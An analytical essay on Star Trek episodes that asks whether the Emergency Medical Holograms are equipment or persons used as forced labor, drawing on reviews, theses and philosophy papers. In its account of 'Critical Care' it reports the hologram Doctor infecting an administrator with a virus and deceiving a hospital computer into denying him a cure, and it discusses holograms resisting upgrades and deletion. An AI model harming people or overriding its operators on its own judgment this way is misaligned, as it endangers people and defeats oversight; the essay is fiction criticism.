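# "Doctor Bashir, I Presume?" and Star Trek's medical holograms as disposable labor

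## What the 1997 episode shows

"Doctor Bashir, I Presume?" is an episode of the American television series *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* that first aired on February 24, 1997. Jimmy Diggs wrote the story and Ronald D. Moore wrote the teleplay. An engineer comes to a space station to build a new medical hologram, which advises him to delete the old one. Two later episodes of a sister series, *Star Trek: Voyager*, showed what happened to the older model: "Life Line" (2000) and "Author, Author" (2001). Together, the three episodes raise the question of whether these holograms are devices that their owner can reassign, alter or switch off, or persons whom Starfleet puts to work without their consent. Starfleet is the exploratory and military service of an interstellar state called the Federation.

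### Holograms and the emergency doctor

A hologram in *Star Trek* is a computer program with a body. Projectors make it visible and force fields make it solid, so it can hold a scalpel or block a doorway. Some holograms only follow a script, but others, including the medical ones, can converse, learn and raise objections.

Lewis Zimmerman, an engineer at a research station orbiting Jupiter, designed the Emergency Medical Hologram, or EMH, and gave it his own face and poor manners. Memory Alpha, a fan-written encyclopedia, compiles its specifications from the various series. The first model, the Mark I, carries more than five million medical protocols and the experience of 47 medical officers. Its memory begins to degrade after 1,500 hours of use, about two months. This limit fairly clearly shows that the EMH was meant to help in a crisis or stand in for a ship's doctor until a new one arrived.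 Someone would then turn it off, since early on it could not do so itself.

The best-known Mark I is the Doctor, aboard the starship Voyager. The ship is lost on the far side of the galaxy, so the emergency program has to replace the whole medical staff, and the crew leave it running for seven years. For much of that time, the Doctor can also leave sickbay by wearing a portable projector, the mobile emitter, on his arm. /Film's *How Emergency Medical Holograms In Star Trek Actually Work* explains the device's origin. Robert Picardo plays both the Doctor and Zimmerman. The Doctor was going to be called "Doc Zimmerman" until Picardo, as he told The Companion, asked the producers not to reveal the name in the opening credits.

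The EMH in the 1997 episode is a different copy from the Doctor. According to Memory Alpha, the script calls it "the normal HOLO-DOC", meaning an ordinary Mark I without the Doctor's years of experience.

Accounts of the episode's origin differ somewhat. According to The Avocado's *You Talking Season 5 DS9 to Me?* (2023), it began with the idea of having Zimmerman visit the station, as a way to get Picardo into the other series. The writers thought this too thin for a whole episode and added a dark secret for Julian Bashir, the station's doctor. Diggs remembered starting with the secret. In *Writing For Star Trek Part VIII*, Di Lella (2003) reports Diggs's story of riding a train to a pitch meeting with no ideas, worrying about his daughter, whose dyslexia was holding her back at school. By the end of the journey, he had a Bashir whose parents had illegally enhanced him as a child. That account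 doesn't mention Zimmerman. Diggs was talking to a friend some years later, so he may have tidied the story up, and both versions could be partly right. But they suggest that the hologram plot and the family plot began separately.

### How Zimmerman builds the new model

Zimmerman arrives at the station Deep Space Nine and tells Bashir that he has come to make him immortal. Starfleet wants a Long-term Medical Hologram (LMH) that can work as a full-time doctor, and Bashir is to be the template. According to Tracy Hemenover's synopsis for TrekCore, the LMH is for postings where life support or living space is scarce and the doctor has no need to leave sickbay. DeCandido (2014), in *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine Rewatch*, gives research outposts and subspace relays (remote communications stations) as examples.

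Captain Benjamin Sisko, who commands the station, asks, "You're not talking about replacing real doctors?" Zimmerman says of course not and adds, "Why is everyone so worried about holograms taking over the universe?" He has clearly heard the question before. His assurance may be a little too quick, since an outpost with an LMH doesn't get a human physician, though perhaps it would never have had one. Sisko is asking about people, and no one mentions the older hologram.

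The work takes three weeks. Bashir begins with a very long questionnaire that covers even what he liked to eat at various ages in childhood. Zimmerman explains that the LMH needs a personality as well as medical knowledge because it will have to deal naturally with patients. Miles O'Brien, the station's engineer and Bashir's closest friend, sets up projectors in the infirmary, and Zimmerman scans Bashir's body, telling him to "just stand there and look like a doctor, if you can." Zimmerman then interviews everyone who knows Bashir. Kira, the first officer, says Bashir doesn't know when to shut up. Worf, another officer, says he doesn't like doctors. Once he is sure that Bashir will never read the interview, O'Brien praises him warmly.

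Bashir's one request is that Zimmerman not involve his parents. Zimmerman says he understands, then makes a note to contact them immediately.

Zimmerman plans to copy the rest of the new program, its medical database and basic software, from the EMH. Deep Space Nine had never had an EMH, because the program was incompatible with the station's alien-built equipment, so he has to install one, and its only role in the episode is to supply this material.

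### Two holograms in the infirmary

The most relevant scene is short, and Moore wrote it as comedy. Zimmerman switches on a first version of the LMH, and Bashir complains that his double's eyes lack his zest for life. Zimmerman then activates the EMH and tells it that he is running a diagnostic, which it accepts. It starts to worry that he is replacing it only when it hears him order the transfer of its data.

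Zimmerman answers that the EMH is being "supplemented by a new long-term program". The EMH looks at the new program and objects, "He doesn't even look old enough to be a doctor." The LMH advises Zimmerman to delete the EMH because, with the LMH there, he has no need of an "archaic piece of software". The EMH is indignant at "archaic". Zimmerman says that they will discuss the matter another time and switches the EMH off. The LMH then turns to Bashir and says it hopes he is more interesting than he seems.

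The LMH's remark may not be a reliable verdict on the Mark I. Nobody with any authority over the EMH has called it obsolete, and the LMH doesn't have Bashir's personality yet, because Zimmerman still has to build that from the interviews. At this point it has Bashir's face and the EMH's software, and DeCandido observes that Alexander Siddig, who plays Bashir, spends the scene doing an impression of Picardo's EMH. The joke is that the LMH dismisses the old model with more or less the old model's own arrogance.

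The other reason is the word "supplemented", which reviewers tend to overlook. TrekToday's *Retro Review* describes the LMH as designed to supersede the EMH, and the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* review calls it a replacement. The two programs have different jobs. A starship with a human doctor would still need a program for emergencies, and an outpost without one would need a program that can run for longer than two months. Given the purpose Zimmerman describes to Sisko, "supplemented" is accurate. But someone would also say it to calm an anxious program, so it is weak evidence either way.

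The EMH's anxiety about its future could be a sign that it has a stake in what happens to it, and anyone inclined to see the holograms as persons will start there. But Zimmerman, a vain man, modeled the program on himself, so it would show wounded professional pride whether or not it felt anything. The EMH complains about its rival's looks and about an insult, but in neither TrekCore's account nor Memory Alpha's does it plead to stay on or ask what will happen to it.

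No one else asks either. Bashir, himself a physician, is in the room when the medical hologram is switched off mid-argument, and neither account mentions any protest from him. The discussion Zimmerman promises never takes place on screen.

### The parents' mistake and the "defective" son

The episode then becomes a family drama. Richard and Amsha Bashir arrive at Zimmerman's invitation, to their son's dismay, and Bashir walks out of a tense dinner with them. They later come to the infirmary to make peace, but mistake the LMH for their son. Richard promises that they will never hint in their interviews that they had Bashir genetically enhanced. The LMH says "All right," and they leave satisfied. It then asks Zimmerman and O'Brien, who have heard everything from the next room, who the visitors were.

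O'Brien later explains that the Bashirs had walked in while the program was running and that Zimmerman thought it would make a good test. The likeness is impressive, since the hologram passes for Bashir in front of his own parents. But the test shows little beyond that, because the LMH hardly has to speak and Bashir hasn't been home in three years.

At six Bashir was small, clumsy and far behind his classmates, and his parents took him to another planet for treatments that raised his intelligence, reflexes, stamina and height. "Everything but my name was altered in some way," he tells O'Brien, in a speech that *Doctor by Doctor* (Grech, 2016) quotes at length. Federation law forbids such enhancements and bars enhanced people from Starfleet and from practicing medicine. Zimmerman plans to report that Bashir is unsuitable as a template, which would set off an investigation, so Bashir decides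 to resign first. His parents get to Sisko before he does. Richard accepts two years in prison, and in exchange Bashir keeps his commission and his license.

The episode largely drops the LMH at this point. The m0vie blog notes that the episode never reveals whether Zimmerman files his report. Memory Alpha lists the project as scrapped once Bashir's enhancement came to light, which would mean the LMH never replaced the EMH it had called archaic.

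Before the settlement, Bashir quarrels with Richard in lines that make people think back to the infirmary. He says Richard used to be his father but became his architect, designing a better son to replace "the defective one". He also says that Jules, the name he used as a boy, died in that hospital. Bashir is talking about designs and built-in flaws soon after his holographic double recommended deleting an older model.

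The parallel holds up to a point. In both cases, someone sets out to make a better version, and the earlier version has no say. Bashir angrily voices a complaint that the EMH never gets to finish, because Zimmerman can shut the hologram off.

The comparison is weaker in other respects, though. Bashir was the same person before and after his treatment, unless one takes literally the claim that Jules died in the hospital. The EMH and its would-be successor are separate programs running side by side, and the EMH could in principle continue unaltered. Bashir's case would be closer if Zimmerman had rewritten the Mark I instead of building a new program. The motives also differ. Amsha says that she and Richard acted out of love after watching their son fall further behind every day, and Bashir comes to believe her. Zimmerman is carrying out an assignment and shows the EMH no tenderness.

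Moore's script never draws the parallel between Bashir and the EMH. Nobody in the quarrel mentions a hologram, and Zimmerman has left the main plot by then to court Leeta, who works in the station's bar. Diggs traced the hurt in the story to his fear that his daughter might one day ask, "Wasn't I good enough for you, Pop?" A viewer can reasonably use Bashir's speech to think about the EMH, but the speech is poor evidence that the writers had the EMH in mind.

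### The sabotage plot that the writers dropped

In an earlier draft of the script, DeCandido reports, Zimmerman has been planting errors in the LMH so that it won't replace the EMH. O'Brien finds out and blackmails him into keeping quiet about Bashir's enhancement. The Avocado gives a vaguer version, in which Zimmerman has unspecified secrets about his holographic work and the truce is between him and Bashir. Both sources say the ending changed because Siddig argued that Bashir's secret should come out, so that it could affect the character and his friends from then on. Making the secret public removed the reason for the deal.

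If the episode had included the sabotage, "supplemented" in the infirmary scene would have been a lie, or at least a hope. Zimmerman would have been secretly protecting the EMH even as he switched it off, and willing to damage medical software that patients would depend on. Neither account explains his motive. He might have cared about the program, or he might just have wanted his own face to stay in the sickbays. None of this reached the screen, so it can't be counted among Zimmerman's actions, but it does show that the writers at one stage treated the EMH's replacement as a real prospect that someone would mind.

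### Where the menial work comes from

Nobody in "Doctor Bashir, I Presume?" sends a hologram to do menial work. TrekCore's synopsis covers the whole episode and contains no scrubbing, mining or talk of reassigning anyone. The EMH's part in the story ends when Zimmerman turns it off.

The idea of medical holograms as disposable labor first appears three years later, in "Life Line", where Zimmerman says that Starfleet put the Mark I holograms to work on waste barges. Memory Alpha credits the waste barges to that episode and the mining to "Author, Author". The three episodes are easy to confuse because they share the same designer and the same actor. The 1997 scene raises the prospect of deletion, and a deleted program does no work, so evidence that Starfleet forces these holograms to labor has to come from *Voyager*. *Voyager* also shows that a redesigned emergency model, the Mark II, displaced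 the Mark I, and that Bashir's double had nothing to do with it.

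## The case that the holograms are equipment

On the equipment view, the Mark I has an ordinary history for technology. Starfleet wanted a temporary stand-in for a ship's doctor. Doctors disliked the Mark I, Zimmerman designed better versions, and Starfleet gave the old copies another job. On this view, Starfleet owes the holograms no more explanation than a hospital owes the old computers it moves to the mailroom. Zimmerman himself argues this more forcefully than any other character, in "Life Line" (first aired May 10, 2000).

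### The dying engineer and the obsolete doctor

At the start of "Life Line", Zimmerman is on Jupiter Station, dying of an unexplained disease that is breaking down his cells. His friend Reginald Barclay, an engineer who has been trying to contact Voyager from Earth, gets a monthly data link working and uses it to tell the Doctor. The Doctor believes he can adapt a treatment from the technology of the Borg, a race of part-machine drones, and asks Voyager's captain, Kathryn Janeway, to transmit his program home. *Life Line* (Wright, 2000) reproduces most of their dialogue. Janeway reminds the Doctor that he is one of thousands of holograms using Zimmerman's technology and that Zimmerman isn't his father. "He's the closest thing I've got," the Doctor answers. She agrees to send him, although his program will fill the whole transmission and the crew's letters will have to wait a month. Seven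 of Nine, a former Borg drone in the crew, still has to remove his singing, chess and painting to make him fit. He protests that these are part of who he is, then lets her do it.

Zimmerman, who has already tried the Mark III, the Mark IV and the best human doctors, assumes that Barclay is joking. The Doctor, who had hoped for a proud parent, hears that he is obsolete and asks whether Starfleet retired his program. Zimmerman replies, "Retired? Not at all!" Starfleet reconfigured the Mark I to scrub plasma conduits, the pipes that carry a ship's power, on waste transfer barges.

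Haley, Zimmerman's assistant, remembers him dreaming of hundreds of holograms saving lives across the quadrant. Instead, people nicknamed them "Emergency Medical Hotheads". Zimmerman shut himself in his lab for two years trying to fix the defects, then gave up and started over with the Mark II. He gave none of the later models his face. He asked Starfleet to decommission the Mark I, but Starfleet overruled him and sent the copies to the barges. He puts the number sent at 675, and Memory Alpha lists 678 Mark I programs in all. If both figures are right, nearly every copy ended up on the barges.

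Zimmerman refuses treatment for days. He rigs the Doctor's scanner to identify him as a Vulcan marsupial, and the Doctor disguises himself as a masseuse to get a proper scan. Barclay calls in Deanna Troi, a counselor who can sense emotions. She asks the Doctor whether he would let an engineer from a hundred years ago repair him. He admits that he would hesitate, so Zimmerman has a reason beyond spite to refuse.

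Then the Doctor's program starts to fail. Barclay says the Doctor is dying. Zimmerman replies that the Doctor's files are just degrading, and offers to send Voyager a more reliable Mark IV. Haley shames him into helping, and he works on the program for 17 hours even though he is sick. He also wants to install new subroutines for compassion and patience. The Doctor asks why Zimmerman can't accept him as he is. "Because you're defective!" Zimmerman shouts. Bashir uses the same word for the boy his parents replaced. The Doctor turns down the upgrade but talks Zimmerman into the treatment, and it seems to work. They part on good terms and pose for a photograph.

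### How good Zimmerman's argument is

The equipment view is most persuasive in the offer of a Mark IV. Voyager needs something that can treat its crew, and a newer program would do that with better manners. Barclay answers that the crew want their friend. No doubt they do, but people also get attached to equipment, such as old cars. Wright draws a practical distinction between an insufferable human doctor, whom patients put up with, and an insufferable program, which someone can upgrade.

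The Doctor doesn't really contest the verdict on the Mark I in general. He tells Zimmerman that he has exceeded his original programming and is not the same EMH Zimmerman created six years ago. If that growth is why he deserves respect, it gives little reason to respect copies that never had those six years. When he learns how many of them are on the barges, he says he's sure they're doing a fine job. He also switches off Zimmerman's talking holographic iguana, Leonard, mid-conversation and flattens a holographic fly with a book. One viewer in MetaFilter's *Star Trek* rewatch discussion pointed out how sensitive he is about being switched off himself.

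The Doctor's defenders aren't much more careful with him. Barclay and Troi deliberately make his program fail to give Zimmerman something to fix, and Barclay then pleads that the Doctor is dying. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek* review of the episode calls the sabotage a massive breach of trust and suggests that it may show how oblivious Starfleet can be to the autonomy of artificial beings.

Troi's empathy is weak evidence that the holograms feel nothing. She realizes that Haley is a hologram because she has sensed no emotions from her. But when Troi first met the Doctor and Zimmerman, she had to ask which of them was Zimmerman, and the same MetaFilter viewer wondered why she couldn't tell. Either the Doctor gives off something that Haley doesn't, or the writers forgot that Troi could sense emotions. The second seems likelier.

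The weakest step in Zimmerman's argument is the claim that the Mark I failed. He faults it for arrogance and irritability, and nobody in the episode mentions a botched operation or a wrong diagnosis. Bad manners do matter in a doctor, and a program can't save anyone if doctors won't switch it on. Still, people usually complain of arrogance in colleagues rather than appliances, and the Mark I got its arrogance from Zimmerman.

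### Haley and the face on the barges

Zimmerman doesn't live by his argument. Haley has been running for nine years, longer than any Mark I. He once canceled a lecture on Vulcan to come home because her program had malfunctioned. When he dismisses the Doctor as just a hologram, she asks whether he feels that way about her, and he can only complain of an ambush. He concedes that "she's only a hologram" while dictating his will alone, but then asks Starfleet to keep her running for as long as the research facility exists, because she has been as real to him as anyone he has known.

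An owner can be fond of a machine and might fly home to fix it because he would miss it. The will is harder to explain that way, because Zimmerman won't be alive to miss Haley when it takes effect. He seems to be providing for her for her own sake. But people also leave instructions about houses and gardens, so the will isn't decisive, and another viewer on MetaFilter found it unclear whether he considers her his ward or his property.

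Zimmerman is humiliated that the Mark I holograms scrub conduits "all with my face", and the m0vie blog takes this as an injury to his self-image, not as concern for them. That seems right, since a man could feel the same about his portrait on a garbage truck. His shame therefore doesn't show that the holograms are persons, but it does make him a poor judge of whether they are junk. Troi compares his seeing the Doctor to looking in a mirror at a reflection he would rather forget.

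### Janeway's replicator

Janeway treats the Doctor as equipment in "Latent Image" (January 20, 1999), and she has a better reason than embarrassment. The Doctor finds traces of an operation on Ensign Harry Kim that only he could have performed, but he can't remember it. With Seven's help, he discovers that someone has blocked his memories from eighteen months earlier. He sets up a camera to identify the culprit and finds that it was Janeway.

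DeCandido (2021), in *Latent Image*, recounts what Janeway was hiding. An alien had shot Kim and another ensign, Ahni Jetal. Their injuries were equally bad, and the Doctor had time to save only one. He chose Kim, Jetal died, and he broke down over the thought that he had favored a friend. Janeway had all his memories of Jetal erased, and she tells him she would do it again. Talking to Seven, she compares him to a replicator (a machine that makes food and other objects) that needs repair.

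Janeway's reasoning isn't callous. Voyager was decades from home with well over a hundred people aboard, and a doctor raving in the mess hall couldn't treat any of them. The fault was also new, since the EMH's designers had programmed it to be dispassionate. It would presumably have picked a patient and moved on if it hadn't been running long enough to make friends. A captain has a dangerous fault in equipment repaired without seeking the equipment's consent.

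But Janeway would have needed a working doctor just as badly if the doctor had been human. She might have been able to erase a human doctor's memories too, since the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* review of "Latent Image" recalls an earlier episode in which Starfleet could remove memories from living people. Only the comparison with a replicator could explain why she needn't ask the Doctor's permission, and the episode undermines that comparison. Seven, who is part machine, wonders whether Janeway would disregard her wishes too. Janeway then tells the Doctor everything, and when he breaks down again she has the crew take turns sitting with him while he works through it, which nobody would do for a replicator. After two weeks he seems no better, and she is at his side, exhausted and feverish.

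### Sold to a hospital

In "Critical Care" (November 1, 2000), a trader named Gar steals the mobile emitter containing the Doctor's program and sells it to Chellick, the administrator of a crowded hospital ship. The Doctor protests that this is kidnapping, but Chellick sees him as a useful device, and at first he functions as one. Green (2004), in *Critical Care*, describes the Doctor refusing to serve thieves until trauma victims arrive and his programming compels him to treat them.

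The theft is little help in deciding whether the Doctor is a person or Starfleet's property, because Gar had no right to sell him and Janeway would chase the thief either way. The events at the hospital are more useful. Its computer rations medicine according to how much each patient contributes to society, and the Doctor starts smuggling drugs to the patients it ranks lowest. Chellick links him to the computer so that he can go only where it sends him. The Doctor then infects Chellick with a low-ranked patient's virus and makes the computer mistake Chellick for that patient, so that it denies him the cure. The hospital then agrees to move some of its sickest patients to the better ward. *Critical Care* (DeCandido, 2021) recounts that the Doctor afterward worries that his ethical subroutines are damaged, and that Seven finds him functioning normally.

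A buyer of equipment would consider an EMH's ethics a defect. An owner can delete them, as the crew of the Equinox, another lost starship, did with their own EMH. But an unaltered Mark I has firm ideas about its purpose, which makes it a strange choice for work on a garbage barge.

### Why not use a simple machine?

In his *Star Trek* rewatch of "Life Line," DeCandido calls the holograms' reassignment to cleaning idiotic. He asks whether Starfleet wouldn't have automatons for that, and why it would give the task to something with a personality. He adds that the programs can't leave their sickbays, so it makes no sense to "send" them anywhere, and asks why Starfleet wouldn't just turn them off.

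The point about sickbays is the easiest to answer, because Starfleet can send a program anywhere that has projectors. In the same episode, the Doctor crosses 30,000 light-years as data, and Barclay carries him into Zimmerman's quarters in a cylinder. But the projectors are a problem. Wright remembers that Voyager's crew tried for years to add them outside sickbay, and he compares a medical hologram on a waste barge to a jet engine in a 1962 Ford Falcon. According to Memory Alpha, the program also takes up fifty million gigaquads of computer memory, more than most humanoid brains hold. Its two-month limit would also be inconvenient in a permanent cleaning job.

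Using the holograms would also have practical advantages, though no character lists them. Starfleet already had the program, and software is easy to copy. A hologram has hands, so it can use tools made for people. The weapon that killed Jetal left the Doctor unharmed, so a hologram might also be safer than a person cleaning plasma conduits, if that work is dangerous. Projectors may have become easier to install, since Starfleet had by then fitted them throughout one ship, the Prometheus. But the Prometheus carried experimental weapons, and a garbage barge must be among the lowest priorities for such refits.

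None of these savings requires the holograms to have personalities. A hologram that only follows a script could do the same work without arguing. Zimmerman was ready to rewrite the Doctor's character in one sitting, so Starfleet could presumably have stripped down the Mark I's. A simple machine wouldn't even need projectors, and if Starfleet switched the programs off, it would lose only their cleaning work. If the holograms are equipment, Starfleet ignored sensible advice from Zimmerman.

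An owner is free to use equipment badly, so DeCandido's objection doesn't prove that Starfleet wronged anyone. But it does mean Starfleet can't claim it had no alternative. If there is any real chance that the Mark I holograms are persons, Starfleet risked mistreating persons to clean conduits it could have cleaned some other way. Perhaps it wanted a cleaner that could think when something went wrong in a conduit. That would be a good reason to keep the personality, but Starfleet would then be relying on the same abilities that make people doubt the Mark I is only equipment.

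### The barges as allegory

A defender of the episode could say that working out the costs misses the point, because *Star Trek* uses aliens and machines to talk about people, and the barges stand for how employers treat workers they no longer want. Wright comes close to this argument when he writes that the Mark I's fate "says more about humanity than it does about the Mark One". Picardo, who shares the story credit, was thinking more of a family than a workplace. The m0vie blog quotes him calling the episode "a father-child drama adapted for a programmer and a hologram", with a structure borrowed from the play *I Never Sang for My Father*.

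The reply works for the family drama. Zimmerman needs a reason to flinch at the Doctor's face, and 675 programs in storage would give him little reason to, because nobody would see them.

The allegory works less well for labor. A surgeon who loses his post may take a cleaning job because he has to eat, and his employer can't put him in storage. The Mark I needs no wages and Starfleet can switch it off, so viewers pity it for a predicament that belongs to human workers. DeCandido is open to allegory, and calls "Critical Care" a "strong enough allegory" of health care, though he thinks it doesn't fully commit to the issues. But the hospital in that episode rations medicine because its society is short of resources after ecological disasters, so the cruelty has a cause within the story. In "Life Line", the only explanation anyone offers for the Mark I's cleaning work is Zimmerman's sarcastic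 remark about Starfleet's "infinite wisdom".

Defenders of the equipment view also can't easily use this reply, because the barges can stand for mistreated workers only if viewers already see the Mark I holograms as something like workers. A viewer who sees them as old computers in a mailroom has no reason to be moved.

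## The case that the holograms are forced laborers

On the forced-labor view, sending the Mark I holograms to the barges was wrong because they are, or may be, persons, and nobody asked whether they agreed to go. Sending human doctors there without asking would have been wrong for the same reason. A character in an earlier series made most of this argument before any medical hologram had appeared on screen.

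### Guinan's warning

"The Measure of a Man", an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* that aired on February 13, 1989, concerns Data, an android officer on the starship Enterprise. Bruce Maddox, a Starfleet scientist, wants to take Data apart so that he can build more androids like him. Data refuses, and a hearing has to settle whether he may refuse. William Riker, the ship's first officer, has to argue that Data is a machine. Before switching Data off, he says that a man built Data's hardware and wrote his software, and that Data's purpose is "to serve human needs and interests", as TrekCore's *Episode Quotes* records. Zimmerman could have made the same argument about the Mark I.

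Captain Jean-Luc Picard, who is defending Data, discusses the case with Guinan, the ship's bartender. She tells him that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work. In the rest of her speech, quoted by TV Tropes, a fan-written catalog of storytelling devices, she says they do the work that everyone else finds too difficult or too hazardous. With an army of Datas, she adds, nobody would need to think about their welfare or how they feel. Picard says she is talking about slavery. Guinan, who has been leading him to the word, replies that it seems a little harsh.

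Picard uses the idea to question Maddox at the hearing. *Data and the nature of sentience*, a discussion on Physics Forums, reproduces the exchange. Maddox wants hundreds or thousands of androids to replace humans in dangerous situations, and concedes that they would be expendable "to some extent". Picard replies that one Data is a curiosity, but a thousand might be a new race, and humanity would be judged by how it treated them.

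According to this argument, a single android is rare, so people look after him whatever they think he is. Copying removes that protection, because losing one copy matters little to the owner. The owner then gives the copies the jobs that people refuse, and everyone who benefits has a reason not to ask whether the workers mind. If the workers are persons, this is slavery, even though nobody decided to enslave a person.

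Most of that would also be true of dishwashers, so the argument depends on whether the holograms are persons. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), a philosophy paper that mentions *Star Trek*, likewise argues that if such machines really are persons, owning them is holding slaves. It adds that not knowing would be "only a partly mitigating excuse". This helps the forced-labor view, because its supporters can then object to how the Mark I holograms are treated without first proving that they are persons. But the paper also warns against sacrificing real human interests for machines that have no interests worth the sacrifice. That danger looks small for the Mark I if DeCandido is right that Starfleet could have used automatons on the barges.

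The judge ruled that Data had the freedom to choose, though she didn't know whether he had a soul. The Mark I holograms don't seem to have benefited from the ruling. Hundreds of them, all identical, do the kind of work Guinan described. Maddox planned his androids for dangerous jobs from the start, whereas Starfleet built the holograms as doctors and found other work for them later. The m0vie blog's review of "Author, Author" presents that episode as evidence of how little the Federation had changed in the twelve years since Data's hearing.

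### "Photons Be Free"

"Author, Author" aired on April 18, 2001, eleven months after "Life Line". Voyager now has a live link to Earth for eleven minutes a day, and the crew draw lots for three-minute calls. The Doctor gets the first call and uses it to contact a publisher, Ardon Broht. He has written a holonovel, an interactive story in which the player takes a role alongside holograms. Broht compares him to Tolstoy and wants to release it at once, but the Doctor insists on revising it first. Tom Paris, Voyager's pilot, persuades the Doctor to let him try it.

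In his *Star Trek* rewatch, DeCandido complains about the holonovel's nine-minute introduction. The player then becomes the EMH of the starship Vortex, whose officers are thinly disguised versions of Voyager's. Captain Jenkins is Janeway with darker hair, and Lieutenant Marseilles is Paris with a mustache. Marseilles comes to sickbay with a mild concussion while another crewman is minutes from death. The first officer orders the EMH to treat Marseilles first. When the EMH refuses, Jenkins shoots the dying man and tells the EMH he is now free to treat Marseilles.

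Other members of the crew play the later chapters. B'Elanna Torres, the chief engineer, has to carry a mobile emitter that she guesses weighs fifty kilos. Her double in the novel tells her that an EMH is a tool, and that "tools can be replaced". Neelix, the ship's cook, faces an inquisition over the subroutines the EMH has added to himself. Harry Kim takes part in an escape with help from Three of Eight, the novel's version of Seven of Nine. Janeway plays the final chapter, in which Jenkins destroys the EMH by having him decompiled. Three of Eight protests that people will one day learn of the crime.

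Jammer's Reviews finds the novel "way melodramatic" but engaging. Parts of it resemble life on Voyager more than the crew would like. *Holo-Pursuits*, Parrent's 2017 doctoral thesis at the University of Canterbury, links the last chapter to Janeway's erasure of the Doctor's memories in "Latent Image". The giant emitter also has some basis in fact. The Doctor tells Torres that it stands for the burden of being different from everyone else, while Janeway objects that the real emitter liberates him. Both are right, because the emitter lets him leave sickbay but anyone can take it from him, as Gar did in "Critical Care".

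When Janeway asks whether he feels oppressed, the Doctor says he was thinking of his "brothers" near Earth. He tells her that hundreds of Mark I holograms are "condemned to a menial existence, scrubbing conduits, mining dilithium" (a crystal used in starship engines). He compares himself to earlier writers who drew attention to the oppressed. His view of the holograms has changed a good deal in under a year. In "Life Line" he had said he was sure the ones on the barges were doing a fine job.

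The novel is a strange protest about labor, though, because the player doesn't scrub a conduit or mine anything in any chapter that TrekCore or Parrent describes. The hero is a ship's doctor whose colleagues insult him and stop him from practicing properly. His life is a much worse version of the Doctor's own, and the Doctor says in his defense that he is writing what he knows. Someone who played the novel without having heard of the barges might conclude that rudeness from officers was the main problem medical holograms faced.

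### Why the crew take offense

At first, Torres and Kim think Paris is overreacting. Torres says nobody will believe that a Starfleet crew shoots its patients. Once more of the crew have played the novel, they are hurt too, and Janeway asks the Doctor to consider how his friends feel. He refuses to compromise. According to TrekCore's *Author, Author Synopsis*, he then opens the program to make final revisions and finds that Paris has replaced the story with one in which the player assists an overbearing, obnoxious chief medical officer.

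Paris has kept the original safe. He says he wanted to show the Doctor that players will take the characters for the real people. He is most bothered that the immature, self-indulgent Marseilles seems to reflect what the Doctor really thinks of him.

The complaint is fair, because a mustache isn't enough to disguise a crew member, and most people on Earth have never met Voyager's crew and would have little besides the holonovel to judge them by. Neelix persuades the Doctor that he can make the ship harder to recognize and still keep his theme, then gives up his own call so that the Doctor can ask Broht for more time. Broht publishes the unrevised version anyway, which leads to a hearing on whether a hologram has an author's rights.

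By then the crew are not talking about the miners. The Doctor tells Janeway about hundreds of holograms doing menial work, and she replies by talking about his friends' feelings. No one aboard offers to raise the matter with Starfleet in either TrekCore's account or Parrent's, although the new link puts the crew in touch with an admiral. Parrent says the issue of holographic rights gets lost in the crew's disappointment with the Doctor. The m0vie blog is harsher and calls the main characters shallow and self-centered.

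The crew later testify that their friend the Doctor is a person, so that judgment seems too harsh, but they don't testify for the miners. The Doctor forgets the miners too. Parrent observes that after the hearing he is upset about the damage to the crew's reputation, not about the ruling's failure to help other holograms.

### The holograms in the mine

The last scene takes place four months later, on an asteroid where hundreds of Mark I holograms, all with the Doctor's face, mine dilithium. One of them recommends "Photons Be Free", a program in the holo-lab, to another and calls it provocative.

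The mining scene is the best evidence for the forced-labor view in any of the episodes. Earlier, viewers had only Zimmerman's word about the barges and the Doctor's about the mines, but here they see the Mark I holograms at work. One of them also recommends a novel to a coworker. This supports the view because the hologram has an opinion and wants to share the experience, neither of which a mining machine needs.

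*From Humans to Androids to Holograms* (Roblin, 2024, in the journal *E-rea*) quotes a much stronger reading by David Greven, who wrote a 2009 book on gender and sexuality in *Star Trek*. Greven calls the miners "enslaved" and their work "brutalizing and incessant". He says they are passing around bootleg copies of the holonovel and that the episode "strongly suggests" a revolution will follow.

Some of this goes further than the scene does. The miners have time for holonovels, so their work can't be quite incessant. The copies may be bootlegs, because the arbitrator ordered a recall. But the crew had urged the Doctor to finish his revisions and find a new publisher, and four months might have been long enough to do that. The revolution is a guess based on one recommendation. Parrent more cautiously finds "a glimmer of hope" in the scene. She compares the miners to Frederick Douglass, who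 escaped slavery in the United States and wrote that slaves' songs first made him understand how it dehumanized people.

Neither hologram complains, which is a problem for the forced-labor view. Parrent calls the Mark I holograms enslaved but also writes that they accept their fate. With human workers, one would ask whether they were free to refuse. That is harder to answer here, because Starfleet reconfigured the Mark I for its new work, and Zimmerman was ready to install patience in the Doctor as an upgrade. If an owner can edit a worker's willingness, that willingness is weak evidence that the work is voluntary, but viewers can't assume that the miners are secretly miserable.

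In *A Trick of the Light* (2019), an essay on the official *Star Trek* website, Oliveira writes that the Doctor is still complaining at the end of *Voyager* that other holograms are "a rights-less labor class". Oliveira mentions this only in passing, because his main concern is the use of real people's faces, including those of dead singers, without their consent. His account of the zombie is more useful. He explains that it began as a slave's nightmare of being dead and still having to work, and he quotes the journalist Amy Wilentz's description of the zombie as "labor without grievance". Oliveira doesn't apply this phrase to the miners, but it describes fairly well what Starfleet would get if it reconfigured a Mark I until the hologram stopped minding.

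### Who speaks for the miners

Parrent makes the fullest scholarly case, in her thesis, that the holograms are an exploited class. She calls them "subaltern", a term scholars of colonialism use for people shut out of the ordinary ways of advancing and being heard. She reads the Doctor's holonovel as "writing back", an idea she credits to the critic Edward Said, in which such people answer the stories that more powerful people tell about them. In most of the Federation's stories, a hologram is something for flesh-and-blood characters to use. The Doctor makes a hologram the hero and forces each player to see the crew from the hologram's side.

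Parrent also tries to explain why Starfleet is reluctant to settle what holograms are. She argues that its starships look classless partly because computers and holograms do the manual labor. In *The Next Generation*, the Enterprise's crew accept microscopic robots and a kind of intelligent sand as living things but balk at a hologram. She thinks this is partly because holograms look unsettlingly human, and partly because recognizing them would force Starfleet to account for how it has used them.

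That is close to Guinan's point that people would rather not think about disposable workers, and it would explain why nobody investigates the mines. It isn't evidence that the holograms are persons, though, because an owner with a motive to deny that they are may still be right.

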